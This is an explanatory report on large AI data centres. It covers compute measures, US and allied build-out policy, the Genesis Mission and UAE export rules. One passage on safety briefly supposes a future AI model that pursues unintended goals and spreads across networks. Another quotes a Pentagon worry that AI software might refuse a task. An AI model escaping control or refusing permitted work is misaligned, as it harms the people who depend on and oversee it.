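# Safety and security arguments for large AI data centres, and the rules on who may use them

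## What large AI compute is and why governments treat it as a security matter

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the chips and buildings that supply it. Most of the compute behind the strongest systems sits in large data centres. Governments subsidise these sites, restrict the chips that go into them and argue over who may use the sites. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) ranks access to compute alongside access to the internet and its undersea cables, and perhaps even energy supply. The states and companies that want large sites give several reasons, which do not all support the same policy: to stay ahead of a rival, to bind allies, to avoid dependence on a foreign supplier, or to gain a means of monitoring AI.

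### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings usually less than 10 km apart, with a common owner or operator and chips specialised for AI. This is the working definition in *Data Centers*, a public database that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits. Many of the chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, come from Nvidia (its H100, H200 and B200 models), while Google and Amazon design their own. Fast cabling connects the cabinets that hold the chips, so thousands of them can work on one task. The newest cabinets give off so much heat that they need liquid cooling, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) notes that older data centres may need major upgrades to house them.

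The chips in an AI data centre cost far more than the electricity to run them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, cites an estimate that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the operator spends on electricity. Operators replace this equipment every three to six years. So the valuable part of a site is hardware that ages quickly and can be moved by lorry.

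To train a model, a developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or other data. After each batch of data, the chips calculate the error in the model's output and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. When a user asks the finished model a question, the chips use the weights to compute an answer without changing them, which engineers call inference.

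A frontier training run, meaning one for a model at or near the highest capability reached so far, uses thousands of connected chips at once. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of the finished model takes perhaps a few dozen. But so many people use the same models that running them, known as inference, takes more compute in total than training them. Google put inference at 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its own workload. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to the exact split today.

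Someone who copies a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it, and needs only a small fraction of the hardware used for training. A government can find the site of a large training run much more easily than it can find a stolen copy.

### The units, and what a gigawatt holds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A chip runs faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, but the numbers are then less precise. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* uses a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100 chip with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the peak is about half that, 990 trillion.

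US export control officials adjust for this difference by using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the 16-bit figures give the same product. The main US control on advanced chips covers those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), so the H100 has more than three times the threshold TPP.

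Now take a site that draws 1 gigawatt in total. Suppose that each H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, that training uses 16-bit numbers, and that the chips average 40% of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data. Then:

- 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 700,000 chips
- 700,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second
- 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 2.8 × 10²⁰ ≈ 360,000 seconds, or about four days

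When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

The result depends on the assumptions. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the time. The power figure is too low for the H100, because an eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 per chip, before cooling. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overhead, which would leave room for only 560,000 to 650,000 H100s. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so analysts count in H100-equivalents, the combined 8-bit speed of all the chips on a site divided by that of one H100. The largest site now operating uses newer Nvidia chips and has about 850,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt of total power if overhead adds 40%. The calculation also assumes that one training run uses the whole site, but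 operators often divide a site among many jobs and customers.

Remote access means using chips in another place over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud provider. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes it similarly and notes that the US rule of November 2026 on remote access does not define the term. The practice became a security question because companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, as the National Law Review recounted in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

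The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, roughly a thousandth of the gigawatt site's total. On the assumptions above, 760 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

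### The scale in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the largest operating site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five sites with the most IT power, which is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
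| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

More power does not always mean more compute. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute. The ranking is also unsettled. Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first on 6 November. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and the gap between the top two sites is smaller than that margin.

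Growth has been quick by any of these measures. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028. The 99 sites in the database have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

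In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters that year, or about 2% of US GDP. They put the world total at almost $1 trillion. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital expenditures of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025.

The United States hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute that year. The US estimate is now a year and a half old, long enough for the record for computing capacity at a single site to have doubled twice. More recent comparisons of individual sites still show a wide gap. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre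 at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Why governments reach for compute

So far, more training compute has reliably produced more capable models. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, in which a model's average error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, mostly because developers paid for ever larger clusters. They add that the curve predicts average error much better than it predicts any particular skill, and that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The number of chips a country or company has is therefore a rough guide to what it can build.

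It is still a better guide than the alternatives, and compute is easier to act on. Sastry and colleagues trace this to four properties.

Outsiders can detect a large AI data centre because it covers several football fields, draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes and needs permits. Its owner might still hide it underground or inside another industrial plant.

Whoever holds the chips can cut off a user's access to compute, whereas anyone who has downloaded a published algorithm or a set of model weights can keep copying it.

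Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed, memory and bandwidth, but they have no comparable unit for researchers' talent.

The supply chain for AI compute is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design when the paper appeared.

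Each property has a limit in practice. A satellite image can show a building and its cooling plant, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. A government needs the operator's records to learn that. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. Ansari also expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, perhaps before the tools for checking are ready.

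### Security and safety

Safety and security are different aims, though politicians and companies often group them together. Security here concerns states and their adversaries. It covers military strength, the position of rivals, the theft of chips or weights, and dependence on a supplier who can cut off access. Clancy and Naugle take this view when they compare AI to air power, where a country that flies from another's airfields can lose the use of them. They would measure national power in AI by total computing speed and the number of frontier models, and none of their measures concerns whether the models behave safely.

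Safety means preventing harm from AI systems themselves. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a future model that pursues goals nobody intended and spreads from network to network. Such a system could do damage no matter which country built it, including the one ahead in AI.

The two aims overlap. Stolen weights are a security loss, and also a safety problem if the thief removes the developer's safeguards. Some writers also treat the first aim as a means to the second. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies in the lead would have "a shot at" making powerful AI safe, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and so to cause accidents. This argument depends on what the leading country does with its lead, since it could win the race and still release a dangerous system. The aims can also conflict, because a rule that slowed every developer could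 reduce accidents but also reduce the leader's advantage.

People who accept one or both aims, or doubt that large data centres serve them, have arrived at six positions:

- A country should build the largest sites on its own soil, so that its companies and armed forces stay ahead of those of its rivals.
- A leading country should also build with allies and partners, who bring energy and capital and who might otherwise turn to a rival's technology.
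- Each state should have sovereign compute, capacity that it can command without another state's consent, and should open part of it to researchers and public bodies.
- Governments should use export controls to keep advanced chips, and the use of them, away from rivals.
- Governments should treat compute as a point of oversight, for example through compute thresholds, which place legal duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set size.
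- The security argument is overstated, and it wins public support for projects whose purpose is mainly commercial.

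## The case for building at home to stay ahead of rivals

The argument that a country should build its largest AI data centres on its own soil has shaped US policy under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Step by step, it runs:

1. More compute produces more capable AI.
2. More capable AI gives a country military and economic power.
3. The country in the lead sets the safety rules.
4. In the United States, electricity and permits limit how fast companies can add compute.
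5. So the federal government should clear the way, with faster permits, land and help with power.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Premises 1 and 4 can be checked against existing figures, but the evidence for premise 2 is much thinner. Premise 3 is an assumption about how the leading country would behave. The conclusion also needs an unlisted premise, that the data centres must be built at home rather than in a friendly country.

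### Compute, power and the lead

*Build AI in America*, published in July 2025 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, makes the case for premise 1. It cites public data and the company's own research as evidence that capabilities grow predictably with the compute and energy used in training. Anthropic expected to use a 2-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. A handful of US companies with similar needs would together need 20 to 25 gigawatts. Inference might use at least as much again, which would bring the total close to Anthropic's headline figure of at least 50 gigawatts for AI in the United States by 2028.

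Anthropic also reached that figure from forecasts of world demand, which ran as high as 117 gigawatts for 2028. The United States accounts for almost half of data centre power use worldwide, and Anthropic reasoned that the country must keep pace with global growth to stay at the frontier. This implies that the United States can lead only if it keeps its share of world capacity, which is a stronger claim than premise 1.

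The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, less than half the 5 gigawatts Anthropic expected. Either frontier training will need less power at a single site than Anthropic thought, or the United States is falling behind the company's schedule.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and now dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, is the bluntest advocate of premise 2. In a May 2026 *Washington Post* article, which Ma (2026) reported in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, he wrote that a shortfall in data storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic". He argues that whoever can sense, decide and act faster will win a future war, and that this takes vast amounts of intelligence, targeting and logistics data, plus enough compute to train AI on all of it.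 He pointed to Ukraine's increasingly autonomous drones, and cited Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Middle East as proof that such buildings are an extension of national power.

Ma also cites the opening days of the Iran war, when the United States and Israel struck thousands of targets with the help of AI-powered software from Palantir. These examples are good evidence that armed forces now depend on AI, but they reveal little about the value of a lead in compute, because the article doesn't give the amount of compute the strikes used and Iran was never a close rival in AI. A dispute with Anthropic over the company's terms of use showed Pentagon leaders how much they rely on AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, asked what would happen if the software went down or refused a task in the next such war, a risk that more computing capacity would not remove.

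The economic half of premise 2 has less support. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names long-term growth, productivity and national security as the stakes. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* models the chips, power and capital the industry could obtain by 2030. It estimates chips equivalent to 80 to 160 million H100s, new power demand of 40 to 90 gigawatts and a cost of about $2 trillion. It treats demand for compute as nearly inexhaustible and leaves forecasting how much the economy will actually use to later research. OpenAI, a very large buyer of compute, helped fund the work.

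The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives the fullest reasons for premise 3 in its 2025 proposals. IFP argues that because training comes before deployment, the country that hosts the training sites will have outsized influence over AI as a whole. Sites at home also let US intelligence agencies protect models from theft and let the government oversee how companies develop them. A government with these powers might not use them to make AI safer. Anthropic's introduction gives national security, economic prosperity and innovation as the reasons for US leadership, but doesn't include safety.

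### Electricity, permits and other limits

Premise 4 depends on how long approvals and construction take. A gigawatt-scale data centre could take up to two years to build, according to Anthropic, and most of the approvals must come before construction starts. A site meant to run in 2028 therefore needed most of its approvals by 2026. Local zoning and federal environmental review can each take years. A new power plant typically waits four to six years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005.

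Anthropic contrasts this with China, where construction permits usually take three to six months and the grid gained over 400 gigawatts in a year, compared with several dozen in the United States. However, China's figure covers power for all uses. China also has far less AI compute than the United States despite adding much more electricity, so electricity alone does not determine which country leads in AI.

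CSIS argues that the US power sector has essentially no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of generation. It says that "failing to secure energy means surrendering U.S. leadership on AI".

US companies have nonetheless built a great deal since these warnings. By November 2026, two sites each had more than a gigawatt of computing equipment. Operators have found ways to avoid relying on the grid, at least for individual sites, and IFP had already noted their growing interest in generating their own power. The premise still holds in a weaker form: the need for permits and grid connections delays projects and pushes companies towards particular places and fuels.

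Some of the bottlenecks are supply shortages, which would remain even if the government approved every permit. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030 when IFP wrote, and Anthropic puts the wait for some domestic grid components, such as transformers, at about three years. Chips are another constraint, since meeting CSIS's forecast would require the world's advanced chip factories to increase their output by 72 to 96% every year from 2025 to 2030.

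### Special compute zones

IFP proposes that the federal government create "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, eventually totalling tens to hundreds of gigawatts. The government would help finance new power plants and speed up their permits. In return, AI and computing companies would commit to much stronger protection against theft.

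The reasoning starts from a market failure. If a foreign state steals a model, the whole country bears the loss, but the developer alone pays for the defences. Developers are also racing each other, so a company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers might fall behind its competitors. IFP therefore wants to tie the security duty to fast access to power, which is what companies want most. They care much less about the price of power, because chips cost so much more than electricity that idle hardware loses them more money than expensive power does.

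To set up the zones, IFP asks the president to appoint an official to coordinate agencies and review which land is suitable. It also proposes exempting some federal financing from environmental review, and using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to speed up permitting and ease equipment shortages. IFP cites two precedents for such speed. China added 25 gigawatts of nuclear capacity between 2014 and 2019, and the first COVID vaccine took nine months.

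Neither precedent involved building power plants in the United States. The bigger weakness is that the bargain works only on companies that need the government's help. A company that can find private land and its own turbines may build without accepting any security duty. The case for IFP's proposal is stronger if premise 4 is true, but it weakens each time a company builds a gigawatt without that help.

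### Orders, plans and federal land

The Biden administration adopted part of this trade in its last week. Its January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, opened federal land to AI data centres. According to IFP, it also required the sites to run on clean energy and introduced initial security requirements for AI and computing companies. IFP thought the security requirements were too weak to stop theft by rival states. It also objected that the clean-energy rule excluded gas and that the order lacked a full plan for faster permits.

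Vice President JD Vance gave the Trump administration's version of the security argument in Paris in February 2025, saying that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with chips designed and made by Americans. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The House Republican Policy Committee summarises the plan's aims as faster innovation, American infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security.

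In the same month, Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order directing agencies to shorten reviews for large data centres and the power plants that supply them, including gas plants. Its stated purposes included national security, prosperity and scientific leadership. It also revoked Biden's order, removing the clean-energy rule, as IFP had wanted, but also the security requirements, which IFP had wanted to strengthen.

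Federal land appeals to planners because it lets developers avoid state and local zoning. Anthropic gave this reason when it recommended that the government lease Defense and Energy department land for data centres and use nearby public land for power. Avoiding zoning also removes a stage at which local opponents can block a project. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its properties: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. But a lease does not connect a site to the grid, and none of the five largest AI data centres operating in November 2026 is on Energy Department land.

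### Stargate's US sites

OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank made the largest private promise in January 2025, when they announced Stargate, a new company that would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure within four years. OpenAI said it would help protect the security of the United States and its allies, and create jobs. By September 2025 the partners had announced US sites with a planned capacity of nearly 7 gigawatts, towards a goal of 10.

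Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts of computing equipment at the end of November 2026. With cooling and other overhead, the total would be between 1.0 and 1.15 gigawatts, about a tenth of the 10-gigawatt goal. No other Stargate site was among the five largest in operation, though smaller ones would add to the total.

Almost half of the four years had passed by then. Large sites take so long to build that most of the capacity would arrive late in that period even if everything went to plan, so the gap does not show that Stargate has failed. The Abilene site provides little evidence for or against the federal measures, because construction in Texas was already under way when OpenAI announced the project, six months before the permitting order.

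### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a federal programme, led by the Energy Department, to speed up science with AI. Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), in the Federal Register, begins with "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order sets up a shared computing platform through which researchers are to reach the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal datasets and AI models from private companies.

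The best-known promise, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", appears in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), published the same day as the order, and not in the order itself. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, applies the goal to all US research and development, which he puts at $1 trillion a year. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) instead gave the aim as doubling the country's research and development *output*. A country can do that by spending twice as much, without getting twice as much from each dollar, as doubling productivity would require.

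Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year. Neither the order nor the launch release sets a baseline or a unit for measuring that growth, so progress in the first year cannot be judged. Some of the mission's narrower targets are easier to check, such as halving, within ten years, the time it takes to bring a new drug to patients.

The order also gave the Energy Department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and a first set of 26 appeared in February 2026, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. After several delays, it presented the platform in a pre-recorded video at a Washington summit on 22 July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* found some of the audience impressed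 and some slightly let down. The video showed researchers choosing an AI model and starting work without waiting for a purchase to go through, and a single sign-on for all partner institutions. These features are useful to a laboratory, but they are administrative improvements, far more modest than the Manhattan Project.

Gil told a conference in Chicago that the mission had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to *Energy GENESIS* by MeriTalk, a trade publication that was a host of the event. That is about one proposal in seventeen. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department added that selection did not commit it to pay.

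Most of the projects are small. The first 278 shared about $250 million, and the largest, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. If that $60 million is part of the $250 million, the others average less than $700,000. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve larger awards made in October, worth $159 million in all. Since the autumn, US agencies have often written "Super Intelligence" where they earlier wrote "artificial intelligence", and the term does not imply a superhuman system. The October awards include work on fusion, enzymes, geothermal energy and chips that can survive in space.

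The department's July breakdown is by lead institution and does not show how much of this work is for national security. The list of challenges gives a rough indication. It had grown to 33 by July, and the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* catalogue lists nine of them, or 27%, under the heading "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats". These nine include faster design of weapon components, new materials for nuclear deterrence and ways to trace nuclear debris to its source. The security share of projects or money may differ widely from the share of challenges.

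Defence appears to have a somewhat larger role when measured by funding. The White House counted more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. FedScoop reported that the Defense Department planned over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027. If the $5 billion includes both sums, defence accounts for roughly 30% of it.

There is also one piece of military hardware, a test vehicle named Aires Tide. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, announced this proof of concept in June 2026, a month before the department selected its first 278 projects. NNSA (2026) credited AI, supercomputing and 3D printing with getting the vehicle from design to flight testing much faster and at lower cost.

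The agency has also approved its first cloud system for classified nuclear data, in collaboration with Amazon, which it will use for Genesis work. Its head, Brandon Williams, explained the choice in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, saying "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace" because industry now invests far more in AI than the government does. His explanation fits poorly with comparisons to the Manhattan Project, which the government led.

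The mission's finances show the same dependence. Partners had committed more than $800 million by July, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and a total of $2.5 billion by late November. These commitments take the form of compute, access to models and other contributions, so the total is not a cash budget. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A November 2026 Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices.

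Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission's impact. In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), he disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research to pay for Genesis. Any money taken from productive research elsewhere would count against gains towards the doubling goal. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November, and the stopgap law that funds the department expires at midnight on 11 December 2026.

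## The case for building abroad with allies and partners

A shortage of power and permits at home is also a reason to build in countries that can supply both quickly. Supporters say building abroad brings security as well as capacity. A government that runs its ministries on Nvidia chips and Microsoft's cloud has less reason to buy from Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and network equipment. It also comes to rely on companies that answer to US law, which gives Washington some say over how it uses their technology. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that US compute abroad can crowd out Chinese technology and that the country that deploys the most compute will have leverage over the rules for its use.

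That leverage lasts only while the host still needs something. A country may keep its chips after a quarrel with Washington, but it has to replace them within a few years, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a model running in a local data centre falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. The host gains leverage too. Their paper compares countries with a meaningful share of the world's AI compute to members of the oil producers' group OPEC, because even a single-digit percentage share would hurt if a government could credibly switch it off.

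### Three versions of the policy

The Trump administration's version, the American AI Exports Program, is closest to a sales campaign. Executive Order 14320 directs the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages of US technology, meaning chips, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications sold together. The department says the aim is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that this leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world".

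Companies had from April to the end of June 2026 to form consortia and apply, and the U.S. Department of Commerce received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Officials will offer the packages to foreign buyers, and consortium members get priority access to federal financing. The department set 30 November as the opening date for a second route, for groups that form around a single deal.

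Selection does not come with a contract, so the 33 designations do not show that any buyer has turned away from a Chinese supplier. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026), an earlier work on a related weakness by two of the Carnegie paper's three authors, urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway.

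Egan would sort exports by how much compute they provide. The United States and its closest allies would keep frontier training, while other partners would get "subfrontier" compute, which is less than the strongest models require. Australia and Britain, which share the AUKUS defence pact with the United States, would qualify for frontier work. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia would get secure data centres, with safeguards so that neither overtakes the United States in compute. Brazil and India would get agreements tailored to each.

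Limiting a partner to subfrontier compute delays its access to a dangerous capability, but perhaps not for long. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. On that trend, two years from now a cluster with an eighth of the compute used to train today's best model could train an equally capable one.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues care more about who governs the host. They want a loose network of democracies, including Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, the UK and the EU, to host most of the buildout. Their goal is to change where the world builds AI data centres, not to speed up construction overall. They would still work with the Gulf states but warn against relying on them too heavily, because of those states' ties to China, their interest in AI surveillance and the danger of war.

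Electricity also limits how many data centres the Gulf can host. Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of US output. The 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly, or more than 5% of the Gulf's 2023 total.

### What draws companies to a country

To find out how democracies could attract data centres, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's GB200 chips in ten countries. For each country the model takes twelve years of revenue and subtracts the cost of construction, chips, power, staff and tax. It discounts later cash flows by about 6% a year, then adds an estimate of what the site would be worth at the end. The result, which they call life-cycle value, is about $10 billion for a US site. They then changed one input at a time:

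| Change at a US site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One year's delay | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion in revenue. The loss in the table is much smaller because the operator still earns revenue later and can put off buying the chips.

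The UAE ranks first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, mainly because a typical project there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation. A project takes 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany, which ranks last. One extra year would move the United States down to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

These rankings leave out the war with Iran, which the paper treats in separate scenarios. A short war that delayed projects by six months and somewhat raised building and insurance costs would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. A long war that delayed projects by a year and raised costs more would put it 7.8% behind, in sixth place.

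The UAE's narrow lead over the United States would not mean much even in peacetime. The model assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every country, yet 5% more revenue raises its value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's advantage. The cost of delay is a sturdier result, and the recommendations follow from it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidise an industry that is already profitable, and to shorten the wait for power instead:

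- Grid operators should charge for places in the connection queue, to drive out speculative requests. Industry insiders say about two-thirds of data centre requests vanish when developers have to pay.
- Governments should give faster reviews to projects that bring clean power or pay for grid upgrades.
- Data centres that agree to cut their demand at peak times should be able to connect sooner. Cuts during just 1% of hours could make room for some 110 gigawatts in the United States and the EU.

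Under a Carnegie proposal, allies would share a fast track for screening foreign investment, adopt common transparency and testing rules for AI developers, and get preferential access to chips. Joe Biden's AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration abandoned, also gave countries different levels of access to chips, partly according to their security ties with Washington. The Carnegie proposal is to negotiate such a system with allies instead of imposing it on them.

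The model measures profit, so a government can use it to learn how to attract a data centre. It does not test the claim that a democracy would use the compute more safely. The paper supports that claim with historical examples of accidents under secretive governments, such as Chernobyl.

### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The UAE is also where the United States has taken the policy furthest. During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a technology agreement and the 5-gigawatt campus. The plan would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan. In return, the UAE offered to protect the chips from diversion. It has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

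The main Emirati company involved is G42, an AI group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. It is building the campus's first cluster, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, together with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. G42 (2025) promised to match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE.

The chips took a year to arrive. By October 2025, US officials had approved exports only to American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, and only after the UAE agreed to matching investments, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 won its own approval in November for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The UAE's ambassador announced the first shipments in May 2026, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

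At OpenAI's Abilene site, about 100,000 GB200 chips needed a little over 200 megawatts. At roughly that rate, 500,000 chips would need about a gigawatt, and filling the whole campus would take nearly five years of imports. G42's 35,000 chips would need only about 70 megawatts, though American companies' chips would add to that.

The finished campus would be more than twice the size of Microsoft's Fairwater site, which is in tension with Egan's advice to keep frontier training at home. G42 describes the campus as providing computing capacity and fast inference to the region, but chips that serve users can also train models. Where frontier training happens would therefore depend on how the operators divide the site and what the two governments allow.

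### The July 2026 rule

Until July 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, changed this on 10 July. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) has the full text of the rule, which works like this:

1. BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, the lists for chemical, biological and missile concerns, and added it to Country Group A:5, which holds Washington's closest export control partners. Exporters to these countries can use more licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without applying each time.
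2. This change alone would have freed the chips, because BIS enforces the chip licence mainly for countries in certain D groups. BIS therefore kept a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE.
3. BIS then exempted a list of approved recipients. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. It covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies in general. It also covers G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight US companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
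4. The approval of G42 and Core42 runs out on 6 April 2027. The American companies' approval has no end date.
5. Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS also "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects some press reports that described the UAE as licence-free. Even companies on the list must obey the separate controls on dangerous uses and users. The November 2026 rule on remote access, which also introduced licences for five other countries, keeps the UAE's existing arrangement, under which chips need a licence unless only preapproved entities take part, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

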